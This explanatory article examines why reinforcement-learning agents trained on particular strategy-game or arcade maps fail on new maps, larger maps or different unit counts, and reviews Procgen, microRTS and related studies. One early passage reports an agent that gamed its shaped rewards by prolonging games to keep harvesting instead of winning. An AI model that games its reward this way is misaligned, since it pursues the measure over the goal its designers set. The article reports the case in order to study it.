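# Why reinforcement-learning agents generalise poorly across generated maps and changing unit counts in strategy games

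## Generated maps, changing armies and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards from its environment. It has produced very strong players of strategy games, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II. But an agent trains on particular maps with particular armies, and it often plays worse, or loses its skill entirely, when someone changes the layout, enlarges the map or adds units. Explaining why requires a few terms, a way to score an agent over many maps, and a precise account of what changed between training and testing.

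### A small strategy game

microRTS is a stripped-down real-time strategy game, which means that both players act at the same time instead of taking turns. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, made it into a training environment cheap enough for a single computer. Two players share a grid. Workers harvest resources, carry them to a base and put up barracks, and the barracks produce light, heavy and ranged fighters. A player wins by destroying everything the other side owns.

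At every step the agent observes the whole grid, with each cell described by 27 yes-or-no values that encode hit points, resources, owner, type of unit and current action. The policy is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns this observation into a probability for each possible action. One full game is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return. Huang and colleagues gave 10 points for a win and subtracted 10 for a loss. They also gave small rewards during the game, such as 1 point for harvesting a resource and 4 for producing a fighter, because an untrained agent almost never wins and would otherwise have little to learn from.

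These extra rewards can raise an agent's return without making it win more often. Zwingenberger (2022), in *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments*, trained a microRTS agent that had the highest return in the comparison, 189.7, and the lowest win rate, 76%. Recordings showed it destroying all but one enemy unit and then continuing to harvest, because prolonging the game brought more reward than winning it. A comparison between maps therefore has to state whether it uses return or win rate.

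### How the agent learns

During training, the network also outputs an estimate of the future return from the current position. This output is called the value function, or critic. Suppose the critic estimates 12 more points, a worker harvests a resource for 1 point, and the critic then estimates 13 more. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, the step went 1 + 13 − 12 = 2 points better than estimated, and this difference is called the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

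Large corrections can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), guards against this. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

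where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. If a worker used to step towards a mine with probability 0.25 and the step proved good, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.30 and then goes flat, so that this observation exerts no further push. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

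PPO repeatedly plays a batch of games with the current policy, computes the advantages, updates the network several times and discards the batch. Huang and colleagues ran 24 games in parallel, and their best agent took 63 hours to train. One such training from one random initialisation is called a training run, or seed. In their experiments, four seeds of the same agent usually reached similar shaped returns, but their records of wins and losses could differ widely, so a single good or bad run is weak evidence.

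Researchers commonly vary this scheme by training an already trained network further on a new map (fine-tuning), presenting the maps in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard (a curriculum), or having the policy play against copies of itself (self-play). In every variant, the updates come from games on the training maps, and the PPO objective includes no term for performance on unseen maps.

### Scoring a policy over many maps

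Procedural generation uses an algorithm with random choices to make maps, instead of designing them by hand. One example is the map generator of Generals.io, an online strategy game about capturing the enemy's general. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it works on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, turns a random 20% of them into impassable mountains and adds 9 to 11 neutral castles. The two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and each has a castle within a radius of 6. On the largest grid, the mountains alone can be arranged in more than 10^100 ways, so an agent will practically never see the same map twice. But the generator gives every map the same density of mountains and puts a castle near each general.

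Call the generator G, a map from it m, and the expected return of policy π on that map R(π, m). The return is an expectation even on a single map, because the policy samples its actions and the opponent may vary. The score of the policy is then its average over maps:

J(π) = E[ R(π, m) ], with m drawn at random from G.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the general word "context" for what is here the map, and require that it stay fixed within an episode and change only between episodes. Zero-shot transfer means playing on new maps, or with new unit counts, without further training. (A network with memory may still adapt during the game.) The usual yardstick is the generalisation gap:

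gap(π) = average of R(π, m) over the training maps − average of R(π, m) over unseen maps.

A policy that wins 90% of its games on the training maps and 55% on new ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The generalisation gap is a misleading measure of skill. A policy that plays at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere, as Kirk and colleagues point out. The gap also shrinks if the unseen maps happen to be easier, even when the policy is no better. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging policies by their performance on unseen maps and using the gap as a supplement.

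*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that the gap between training and test scores can mislead without a random-play baseline. Procgen is a suite of sixteen arcade-style games with generated levels, and researchers typically train agents on 200 fixed levels and test them on others. Keshari measured random play on both sets. In the game Heist, after 25 million training steps, the agent scored 6.94 on its training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On unseen levels, the agent scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15. The agent therefore had no detectable skill on unseen levels, although the gap of 3.94 between its two scores could be mistaken for a partial loss.

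Scores also depend on whether the agent samples from its policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. After 8 million steps on the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. Keshari found that neither rule was always better; in the game Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher. These agents had little training, and many still gave similar probabilities to several actions, which is when the two rules differ. In strategy games, the opponent also has to be the same on both sets of maps, or the gap will partly reflect the change of opponent.

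### Four kinds of test

"The agent fails on new maps" can describe at least four different experiments.

The mildest transfer test uses a new map from the same generator. The layout differs, but mountain density, distances and resources follow the same statistics as in training. Procgen's standard protocol is a test of this type.

A harder test uses maps from another generator or a human designer. The clearest measurement comes from robot navigation rather than a strategy game. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting anything. The maps came from four generators: scattered obstacles ("sparse"), mazes, irregular networks of corridors ("graph"), and layouts assembled from tiles. They trained one policy on each generator alone and a fifth on all four, with three seeds per policy and fresh maps throughout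 training. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on 1,000 test maps per generator.

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

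The policy trained on sparse maps succeeds on 99.5% of new sparse maps, so its success rate on its own generator cannot drop by more than half a point between training and test. It crashes almost every time in mazes, so training on an endless supply of maps from one generator did not prepare it for another. Transfer is better in the other direction, with the maze policy succeeding on 84.6% of sparse maps. The mixed policy roughly equals or beats each specialist on the specialist's own maps, which suggests that the specialists failed because their training lacked variety, not because one network cannot hold all four skills. This last point may not carry over to strategy games, because a robot with no opponent and no economy has fewer incompatible plans to choose between than a strategy-game agent does.

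Changing the size of the map raises separate problems. Some networks cannot accept a larger grid. When a network can, the agent's units still have to travel further and meet the enemy later, and the economy is often different. Zwingenberger's two microRTS maps, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, also differ in harvestable resources (50 and 100). On the smaller map, where the enemy base was close, the agent settled on an early attack using only workers. A drop in performance from the small map to the large one could therefore come from the larger grid, the longer distances or the early-attack plan.

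The last factor is the number of units. Kirk and colleagues class the number of entities as an ordered factor, so a test value can lie inside the range seen in training (interpolation) or beyond it (extrapolation). An agent trained with 5 to 10 units interpolates at 7 and extrapolates at 20. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be much easier, and doubt that standard methods will extrapolate at all without some helpful structure built in.

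Experiments often mix these tests, because a bigger map tends to bring more units and a hand-made map changes many properties at once. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that let researchers control only a random seed, because the seed also changes many properties together, so researchers can't tell which one the agent failed on. They recommend that researchers set the factors they want to study and let an algorithm fill in the other details.

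Some well-known results involve none of the four. The best agent of Huang and colleagues won 91% of its games against 13 scripted and search-based programs, but it played on a single 16 × 16 map and always started in the top left corner. The map is symmetric, so rotating it could cover the other corner. Huang and colleagues left other maps to future work.

### Why the number of units is a problem of its own

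microRTS has six basic action types: do nothing, move, harvest, return resources, produce and attack. If each unit picks one of six, then five units have 6^5 = 7,776 joint actions and ten units have 6^10 = 60,466,176. A network with one output per joint action is hopeless long before the army reaches a realistic size. The true numbers are worse, because an action also needs a direction, a target or a product. Zwingenberger counts 526,848 combinations for a single unit.

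The standard solution is to choose each part of the action separately. The network gives each unit its own action probabilities and multiplies them to get the probability of the joint action, so ten units need 60 outputs instead of 60 million. Splitting a single unit's action in the same way replaces the 526,848 combinations with 78 outputs. However, each unit's choice can't depend on what the others have just chosen, so coordination has to come from the observation they share.

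Even with growth under control, the number of choices changes from step to step as barracks produce new fighters and existing ones die. An ordinary network, however, has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

The simplest way to handle changing unit counts is padding. The designer sets a maximum army size, gives each unit a slot in a long vector, and fills the empty slots with dummy values and a "dead" flag. This cannot represent armies larger than the maximum. Even in smaller armies, a unit may occupy a slot that was always empty during training, so the weights for that slot were never trained on a live unit.

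Per-cell control chooses an action for every cell of the map instead of for every unit. Han, Sun and colleagues (2019) call their version GridNet in *Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI*. The network takes an H × W grid describing the cells and passes it through convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position to combine each cell with its surroundings. It outputs another H × W grid, with action probabilities for every cell. Each unit takes the action of the cell it stands on, and the game ignores the rest. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a player with two workers and a base on a 4 × 5 map issues 20 actions, of which the game uses three. New units need no new outputs, and because all cells share their filters, what the network learns from one unit in one corner applies immediately to every other unit.

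The number of wasted outputs grows with the map's area. A 16 × 16 microRTS map requires 256 × 78 = 19,968 outputs even if the player owns three units. Limited sight also becomes a problem again on larger maps, because each output depends on a neighbourhood of a certain width. Han and colleagues warn that without downsampling layers, a unit on a large grid may overlook others that matter to it.

Han and colleagues trained GridNet in StarCraft II battles of five Immortals (a long-range unit) against five, then tested it without further training at ten against ten and twenty against twenty. It won every game against two scripted opponents. A rival method that made a separate decision for each unit won 76 to 78% of its games at ten and about half at twenty. With a mixed army of Immortals and short-range Zealots, GridNet won 70 to 87% of its games after the armies had doubled or quadrupled in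 size. So an agent can extrapolate to larger unit counts when its architecture supplies the structure that Kirk and colleagues ask for. However, these battles were short, both sides grew equally, and there was no economy to run.

An entity-list network takes a list of units as input instead of a grid. The list can be any length, and the network usually processes it with attention, a mechanism that relates each unit to all the others.

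All three designs can use an action mask, a filter that removes illegal actions before the policy chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, and so a probability of 0.25 each. If the third is illegal, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Training also makes no correction to the illegal action's score.

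How much this matters depends on the size of the map. In Huang and Ontañón's harvesting task, the agent first had to choose the cell of the unit to command. Usually two cells were valid, which is one in 8 on a 4 × 4 map and one in 288 on a 24 × 24 map. With the mask, agents learned the task fully at all four sizes tested, for a return of 40. Agents that were instead penalised for illegal choices never averaged more than 1 on maps of 10 × 10 and above. This was a failure to learn on large maps, not poor transfer. The trained policies also relied on the mask. Removing it after training reduced the return to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest.

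### Five candidate causes

When an agent does fail on a new map, at least five explanations are open, and they predict different things.

An agent that scores poorly on unseen maps may have trained on too few maps. If so, training on more maps from the same generator should raise its score on unseen maps and close the gap with its training score. Alternatively, the learning signal may be too noisy, because returns vary between maps for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices and the critic's errors carry over into the advantages. An agent with this problem also plays poorly on its training maps, so the gap can be small, and a better critic should help even if the maps stay the same.

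A third possibility is that the layouts let the agent memorise a sequence of actions. If every game starts from the same position against a predictable scripted opponent, the agent can win with a fixed list of moves, without reacting to the enemy. An agent that has learned this way should do worse as soon as starting positions are randomised, even on a familiar map.

An agent's architecture may be tied to a particular map size or a maximum number of units. A layer that flattens the whole grid into a single vector accepts only the grid size it was built for, and padding the unit list to a fixed length limits how many units the agent can handle. The sign of this problem is that the agent copes with new layouts of the original size but fails when the map dimensions or unit count change.

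Finally, the maps may require different strategies, such as an early rush on a small map and a slow build-up on a large one. If so, a single network should do worse than separate specialist networks even on maps it has trained on, and training on more maps of the same kinds would not by itself remove the conflict between strategies.

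## Arcade games: how many training maps are enough

The simplest explanation for an agent's failure on new maps is that it trained on too few maps. Arcade games made this easy to test, because the player controls a single character and an algorithm can generate thousands of new levels, the arcade term for maps. Much of what researchers believe about the effect comes from two experiments. A 2018 experiment compared hand-made levels with generated ones in four games, and a 2020 experiment measured how many training levels an agent needs.

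### Hand-made levels against generated ones

In 2018, researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) suspected that such agents were memorising sequences of actions. They chose four of the more than 160 simple two-dimensional games in General Video Game AI (GVGAI). In Zelda, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while fighting or avoiding enemies. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The player collects gems while under fire in Solarfox and while avoiding falling rocks in Boulderdash.

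Each game had five human-made levels. Justesen and colleagues wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. A higher setting adds dangerous or collectable objects and complicates the layout, and in Frogs and Boulderdash it also enlarges the playable area. The generators can produce about 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty. The agent received a new level in every episode.

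The agents learned from screen pixels with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older algorithm that uses a critic and advantages like PPO but has no clipping. Some trained on one human-made level, some on four, and some on generated levels of constant difficulty. For the rest, the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. Because these steps are equal, the difficulty settles where the agent wins about half its games.

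The table gives average scores in Zelda after 60 million training steps. Each trained agent's score covers four training runs, with 30 test games per run.

| Training levels | Human-made level 0 | Human-made level 4 | New generated levels, difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Human-made levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
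| Generated, difficulty follows success | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| (Random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| (Highest possible score) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on one level scored close to the maximum on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four human-made levels. Training on generated levels produced skill that carried over to new generated levels, though performance was well short of perfect. On human-made level 4, however, the best agent had trained on only four levels, all human-made. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single test level, but it suggests that the kind of training level matters as well as the number.

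In Frogs, agents that trained only on the hardest generated levels never learned to win. Agents whose training levels got harder as they won more went on to win 57% of their games on new levels at that hardest setting. The game's only reward is at the goal, which random play almost never reaches. The easy levels were shorter, so an untrained agent could reach the goal by luck and learn from it. Yet the agents trained this way won no games on the five human-made levels.

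The adjustable difficulty failed in Boulderdash. The agents never got past a difficulty of 0.2, apparently because enemies and boulders killed them as soon as more than a few appeared. They therefore trained only on easy levels and scored about as well as random play on the human-made ones. Agents trained at constant full difficulty did better, scoring 5 to 10 on the human-made levels, where random play scored 0.7 to 3.5 and the maximum was 44 to 58. Constant difficulty also worked better in Solarfox, where the agent trained that way reached 45% to 76% of the maximum on the human-made levels, although this result comes from one training run.

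To see why transfer differed so much, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and projected them and the human-made levels onto a plane where similar levels lie close together. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels were far from the generated ones, which were more varied and cave-like. In Frogs, one human-made level had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost on those four as well, which Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain. Layout similarity, at least as measured by this projection, is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy will transfer.

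When an agent trains on only one or two levels, the choice of levels makes a large difference. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained A2C agents on at most two of the five levels of four GVGAI games. In Zelda, the first two levels together contain three enemy types that move at different speeds, and agents made little progress on those levels. Only one pair of levels, with fewer enemy types, produced agents that consistently completed levels. Balla and colleagues also found that randomness within a game improved transfer, presumably because a memorised sequence of actions stops working, but too much randomness kept agents from learning even their training levels.

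### Procgen counts the levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) measured how generalisation changes with the number of training levels. Each game in their suite, Procgen, has a generator that varies the layout, the artwork, and the positions and timing of objects. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. For every game, they made training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and trained PPO on each set for 200 million steps, with four seeds. They then tested the agents on the full range of levels.

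In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. This figure is specific to these games, generators and networks, but it is much larger than the handful of maps many agents train on. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for later research (200 in an easier version of the games), which is close to the number at which transfer starts to appear. The gaps in later Procgen studies are therefore partly due to the number of levels, which was deliberately chosen to make generalisation difficult.

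In many Procgen games, once the training set had passed a certain size, agents scored higher on the training levels as more levels were added. This is surprising because in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so performance on it falls. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels within a game differ widely in difficulty. In Maze, they range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. An agent that moves at random will often find the cheese in a tiny maze but rarely in a large one. If what it learns in small mazes also helps in slightly larger ones, it begins to collect rewards there too, and can progress to larger mazes even though nobody ordered the levels by size. With few levels, some of the intermediate sizes may be missing, and an agent that merely memorises its small mazes learns nothing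 that helps in large ones.

A further test supports this account. Cobbe and colleagues picked one especially hard level in each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps, its average return was zero in all eight games because it almost never encountered a reward to learn from. Similarly, agents in Frogs learned the hardest levels only when they also encountered easier ones. Neither experiment isolates the mechanism, which would require removing the easy levels from a large training set while keeping the number of levels the same.

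If the account is right, adding maps can help an agent that plays badly even on its training maps. Some Procgen agents trained on 500 levels had a small gap between training and test scores only because they did poorly on both.

### Apparent competence on a fixed sequence

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the first level, moved to the next after each success, and ended at the first failure. Older arcade benchmarks, long used to compare algorithms, work in roughly this way. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games but rarely got beyond the twentieth.

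Cobbe and colleagues tested the agents on the same games, with the levels drawn in random order. The agents had improved steadily during training, but their scores collapsed in the test, which showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

The set-up makes memorisation easy. Every episode starts in the same position and Procgen's games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Later levels appear only after the agent has solved the earlier ones, so most of its experience comes from the early levels. The training data is therefore less varied than one would expect from the number of levels.

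### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues also compared four convolutional networks of different sizes, each trained on 500 levels. The smallest, a design researchers had long used for Atari games, almost completely failed to learn. The other three shared a deeper design, IMPALA, with one, two or four times the original number of channels (the separate feature maps that each layer computes). Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The larger IMPALA versions learned faster and scored higher on unseen levels.

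Bigger networks can generalise better to new levels, even though one might expect them to memorise more. One possible reason is that a network also needs capacity to handle many different levels with a single rule, and without enough of it cannot even fit the training set.

Later work showed that generalisation depends on more than network size. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) began *Impoola* after a programming mistake shrank one layer of an IMPALA network to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. In the standard design, that layer receives the whole final feature map as one long vector, with separate weights for each position, and holds 84% of the parameters. *Impoola* instead averages each feature over all positions before passing it to the layer. Across all sixteen games, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the IMPALA network,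 with 35% fewer parameters.

In the easier version of the games, the two designs differed only slightly on training levels but clearly on new ones. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the original network depends too much on an object's exact position. When they shifted the characters in the image, the original network's action probabilities changed considerably, while the averaging network's changed much less. Averaging helped most in games whose view does not move with the player, where the character and other objects can appear anywhere in the image.

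### Why a perfect policy for the training maps can be a bad one elsewhere

So far, the trouble has looked like ordinary overfitting, which also affects image classifiers. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. Its example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which is always correct. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading maps is the best policy. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5% of the time, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse policy in every training zoo.

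A smaller example shows how much this can lower the score. An agent stands before two doors, one of which hides the exit. Opening the wrong door loses 1 point and leaves the agent where it was, and the game ends after 20 attempts. The map's layout always determines the correct door. The agent has learned to read the layout without error on its training maps, but on a new map it reads the layout correctly with probability 0.64.

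| Policy | Average score on training maps | Average score on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the door the layout seems to indicate | 0 | −7.2 |
| Open that door first, then the other one | 0 | −0.36 |
| Open the indicated door with probability 4/7 at each attempt | −0.75 | −0.96 |

The first policy is wrong on 36% of new maps, where it opens the same wrong door 20 times, so it loses 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points on average. The second policy remembers its mistake and loses at most one point. The third has no memory but chooses at random until it finds the correct door. If it picks that door with probability q, it makes (1 − q)/q mistakes on average before it succeeds. Its average loss on new maps is therefore 0.64 × 3/4 + 0.36 × 4/3 = 0.96 points. The probability of 4/7 is the best choice for a policy without memory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy should choose each option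 in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right, which gives √0.64 : √0.36 = 4 : 3.

The first two policies both score perfectly on the training maps, so training doesn't favour either. They differ only after a failed first attempt, which never happens on those maps once the agent has learned to read the layouts. Training discourages the third policy, because it loses points on maps where the first door is always right. An agent could randomise only on unfamiliar maps, but it has no incentive to learn this when it is trained to maximise return on familiar ones.

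Stated generally, let D be everything the agent experienced on its training maps. Many possible environments M agree with D and differ in how unseen maps behave. The expected return on new maps is then

J(π) = E[ R(π, M) ], with M drawn from the environments compatible with D, weighted by how probable each is.

Standard training finds a policy that is best for one such M. The agent does not know which M is the true one, so it lacks information that matters for its decision even when it can see the whole map. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard term for decisions with incomplete observation.

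A policy that is optimal in most possible environments can still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the remaining 1%. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability but loses about 1 point per step on average (0.99 − 2.00). An agent that picks at random between this action and doing nothing loses half as much. Ghosh and colleagues also construct cases in which an uncertain agent does best by taking an action that isn't the best one in any environment it considers possible.

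The first test of the argument used pictures of clothing. The agent had up to 20 guesses to name the category of each picture and lost a point for each wrong guess. It was trained on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm, and when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same answer. Two modified agents matched its score in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

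For Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the 200 training levels, and penalises each for deviating from the combination of all four. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Where the four disagree, which should happen mostly in unfamiliar situations, the combined policy spreads probability over several actions. LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and equalled it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

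It is harder to say how much of LEEP's advantage comes from handling uncertainty, because averaging over several networks often helps anyway. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues trained a group of policies without the penalty, and it did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. The PPO agents also had a bonus for random behaviour, so randomness alone was not enough. This follows from the theory, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in a given situation, and the usual bonus ignores this.

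Newer measurements also fit this argument. In Heist, where the player needs keys to reach a gem in a maze, Keshari found that after 8 million training steps, agents completed about 29% of unseen levels when they sampled their actions and 5% when they always took the most probable one. Random play completed 32%. Plausibly, agents do worse without randomness because they keep repeating moves that fail. Keshari tested one alternative explanation, that the probability of the agent's preferred move was split among several equivalent buttons, but merging these buttons did not solve the problem. He did not isolate the mechanism.

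### Regularisation and image augmentation

If more levels are unavailable, researchers can try to improve generalisation from the existing ones through regularisation or image augmentation. Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Image augmentation alters the observations in ways that should not affect the right action, such as shifting or recolouring the image, so that the network learns to ignore such differences.

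*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) combines the two ideas. Its method blends observations from different training levels, and their training targets in the same proportion, so that the network also learns from intermediate cases. The experiments mainly used six Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, and tested the method with both PPO and Rainbow, which belong to different families of algorithms. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses a form of regularisation that penalises complexity directly. PPO agents trained with this penalty on 500 hard levels reached higher final scores on unseen levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper.

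These methods change how the network represents its input. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, better representations cannot solve the whole problem, because the network will still be wrong on some new maps and the policy also has to cope with those errors.

### Procgen after six years

Agents trained on 200 levels still score well below the maximum on new ones, but the scores have risen. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels and tested them on unseen levels, using a scale where 0 is a trivially achievable score and 1 is roughly the best possible. Their starting algorithm, VSOP, averaged 0.42. The average rose to 0.64 when they gave the network the last 16 images instead of one, extended its filters over time as well as space, and doubled its width.

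An intermediate version of the network, with eight images and no added width, did not help PPO and made it worse in some games. Because VSOP is designed to explore more, Jesson and Jiang hypothesise that PPO collects too little new information for a more powerful network to use, so the network memorises repetitive data instead. If they are right, the training variety an agent gets from 200 levels depends on how much of them it explores.

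Maze and Heist have remained the hardest games for transfer. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) reports that most methods had long done only slightly better than a random walk in these games. The same study trained networks to imitate expert players on 200 levels. The imitators' scores on new levels declined slightly as training went on when the experts had full information, but kept improving when the experts lacked some of it. One would expect this from the zoo example, because experts who can't see the answer have to search for it, and searching also works in an unfamiliar maze.

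The number of training levels also affects generalisation outside Procgen. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO on growing sets of generated Super Mario levels and tested it on 1,000 others. Performance on the new levels generally improved with the number of training levels.

Agents can stop improving even with an almost unlimited supply of levels. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Kinetix, which generates tasks in a simulated two-dimensional physical world. With the standard settings, PPO stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse, although it kept receiving new tasks. When the researchers ran more than a million tasks in parallel, so that each update used far more data and was less noisy, performance rose steadily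 up to a trillion steps. The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test transfer to another generator.

### From one character to an army

Cobbe and colleagues expected many of their findings to apply in more complex settings. The risk that agents memorise their training maps is the finding most likely to apply to strategy games. These games often have only a few hand-made maps, and an agent that trains on four or five sees far fewer maps than there are levels in even the smallest Procgen training set.

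The figure of 10,000 levels does not carry over to microRTS. Procgen deliberately emphasises visual recognition and quick reactions, and its generators also vary backgrounds and artwork. An agent may therefore need some of the levels only to learn which visual details to ignore. Observations in microRTS contain no artwork, so recolouring them would be pointless.

Other differences make strategy games harder. Jesson and Jiang describe the levels of a Procgen game as sharing the same underlying strategies. A longer maze requires more of the same skill, whereas different strategy-game maps can require incompatible plans. A varied opponent may prevent memorisation, as Balla and colleagues observed with random events, while a predictable one removes much of the variety that new maps provide.

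The arcade experiments offer almost no evidence about changing unit counts. The Procgen agent always controls one character with the same 15 actions, however many enemies appear. Kinetix does vary the number of objects, but Beukman and colleagues trained and tested separately for small, medium and large scenes. The experiments also offer little evidence about map size, because Procgen's mazes differ in size but always reach the network as images of 64 × 64 pixels. Averaging over positions, as Trumpp and colleagues' network does, would let a network accept maps of any size. But Balla and colleagues, who tried the same technique, point out that it discards information about where things are. An agent needs that information to give orders to units in particular cells.

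## Episode-to-episode variance and the value function

An agent can train on thousands of maps and still learn badly, because the result of a single game is an unreliable sign of how well it played. On random maps, the return depends on the map as well as on the choices of the agent and its opponent. An agent may win a careless game because its base is beside a rich mine, or lose a careful one because its base is behind a wall of mountains. The training algorithm has to estimate from such results which actions were good.

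### Variance within maps and between maps

Let R be the return of one game and m its map. The law of total variance splits the variance of R into two parts:

Var(R) = E[ Var(R | m) ] + Var( E[R | m] ).

The first term is the variance in return when the agent plays the same map repeatedly, averaged over maps. The second measures how much the average return differs from map to map.

Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the current policy wins 90% of its games on half the maps and 10% on the other half. On an easy map, the average return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The squared return is always 1, so the variance on that map is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. On a hard map, the average is −0.8 and the variance is again 0.36. Over all maps, the average return is 0 and the total variance is 1. Differences between maps account for 0.64 of that variance, and differences between games on the same map account for the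 other 0.36.

The critic determines how much of this variance reaches the policy. Without intermediate rewards or discounting, the advantage of an opening move is roughly the final return minus the critic's initial estimate. A critic that can distinguish the two maps estimates 0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other, while one that can't does best by estimating 0 for both.

| Result | Advantage if the critic recognises the map | Advantage if it does not |
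|---|---|---|
| Win on an easy map | +0.2 | +1 |
| Loss on an easy map | −1.8 | −1 |
| Win on a hard map | +1.8 | +1 |
| Loss on a hard map | −0.2 | −1 |

The first critic removes the 0.64 from the advantages, so an expected win changes the policy little and a rare win on a hard map changes it a lot. The second critic leaves it in, so training reinforces most of what the agent does on easy maps, including its mistakes, and discourages most of what it does on hard ones.

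On average these errors cancel, because subtracting a number that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected update unchanged. But cancelling them takes data. If the noise in an update grows in proportion to the variance of the advantages, the second critic needs 1.00 / 0.36, or about 2.8 times as many games for the same precision. The usual remedy, according to *Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to play many levels in parallel and so collect a larger and more varied batch. (This requires maps in random order, since a batch from a single map cannot average out differences between maps.)

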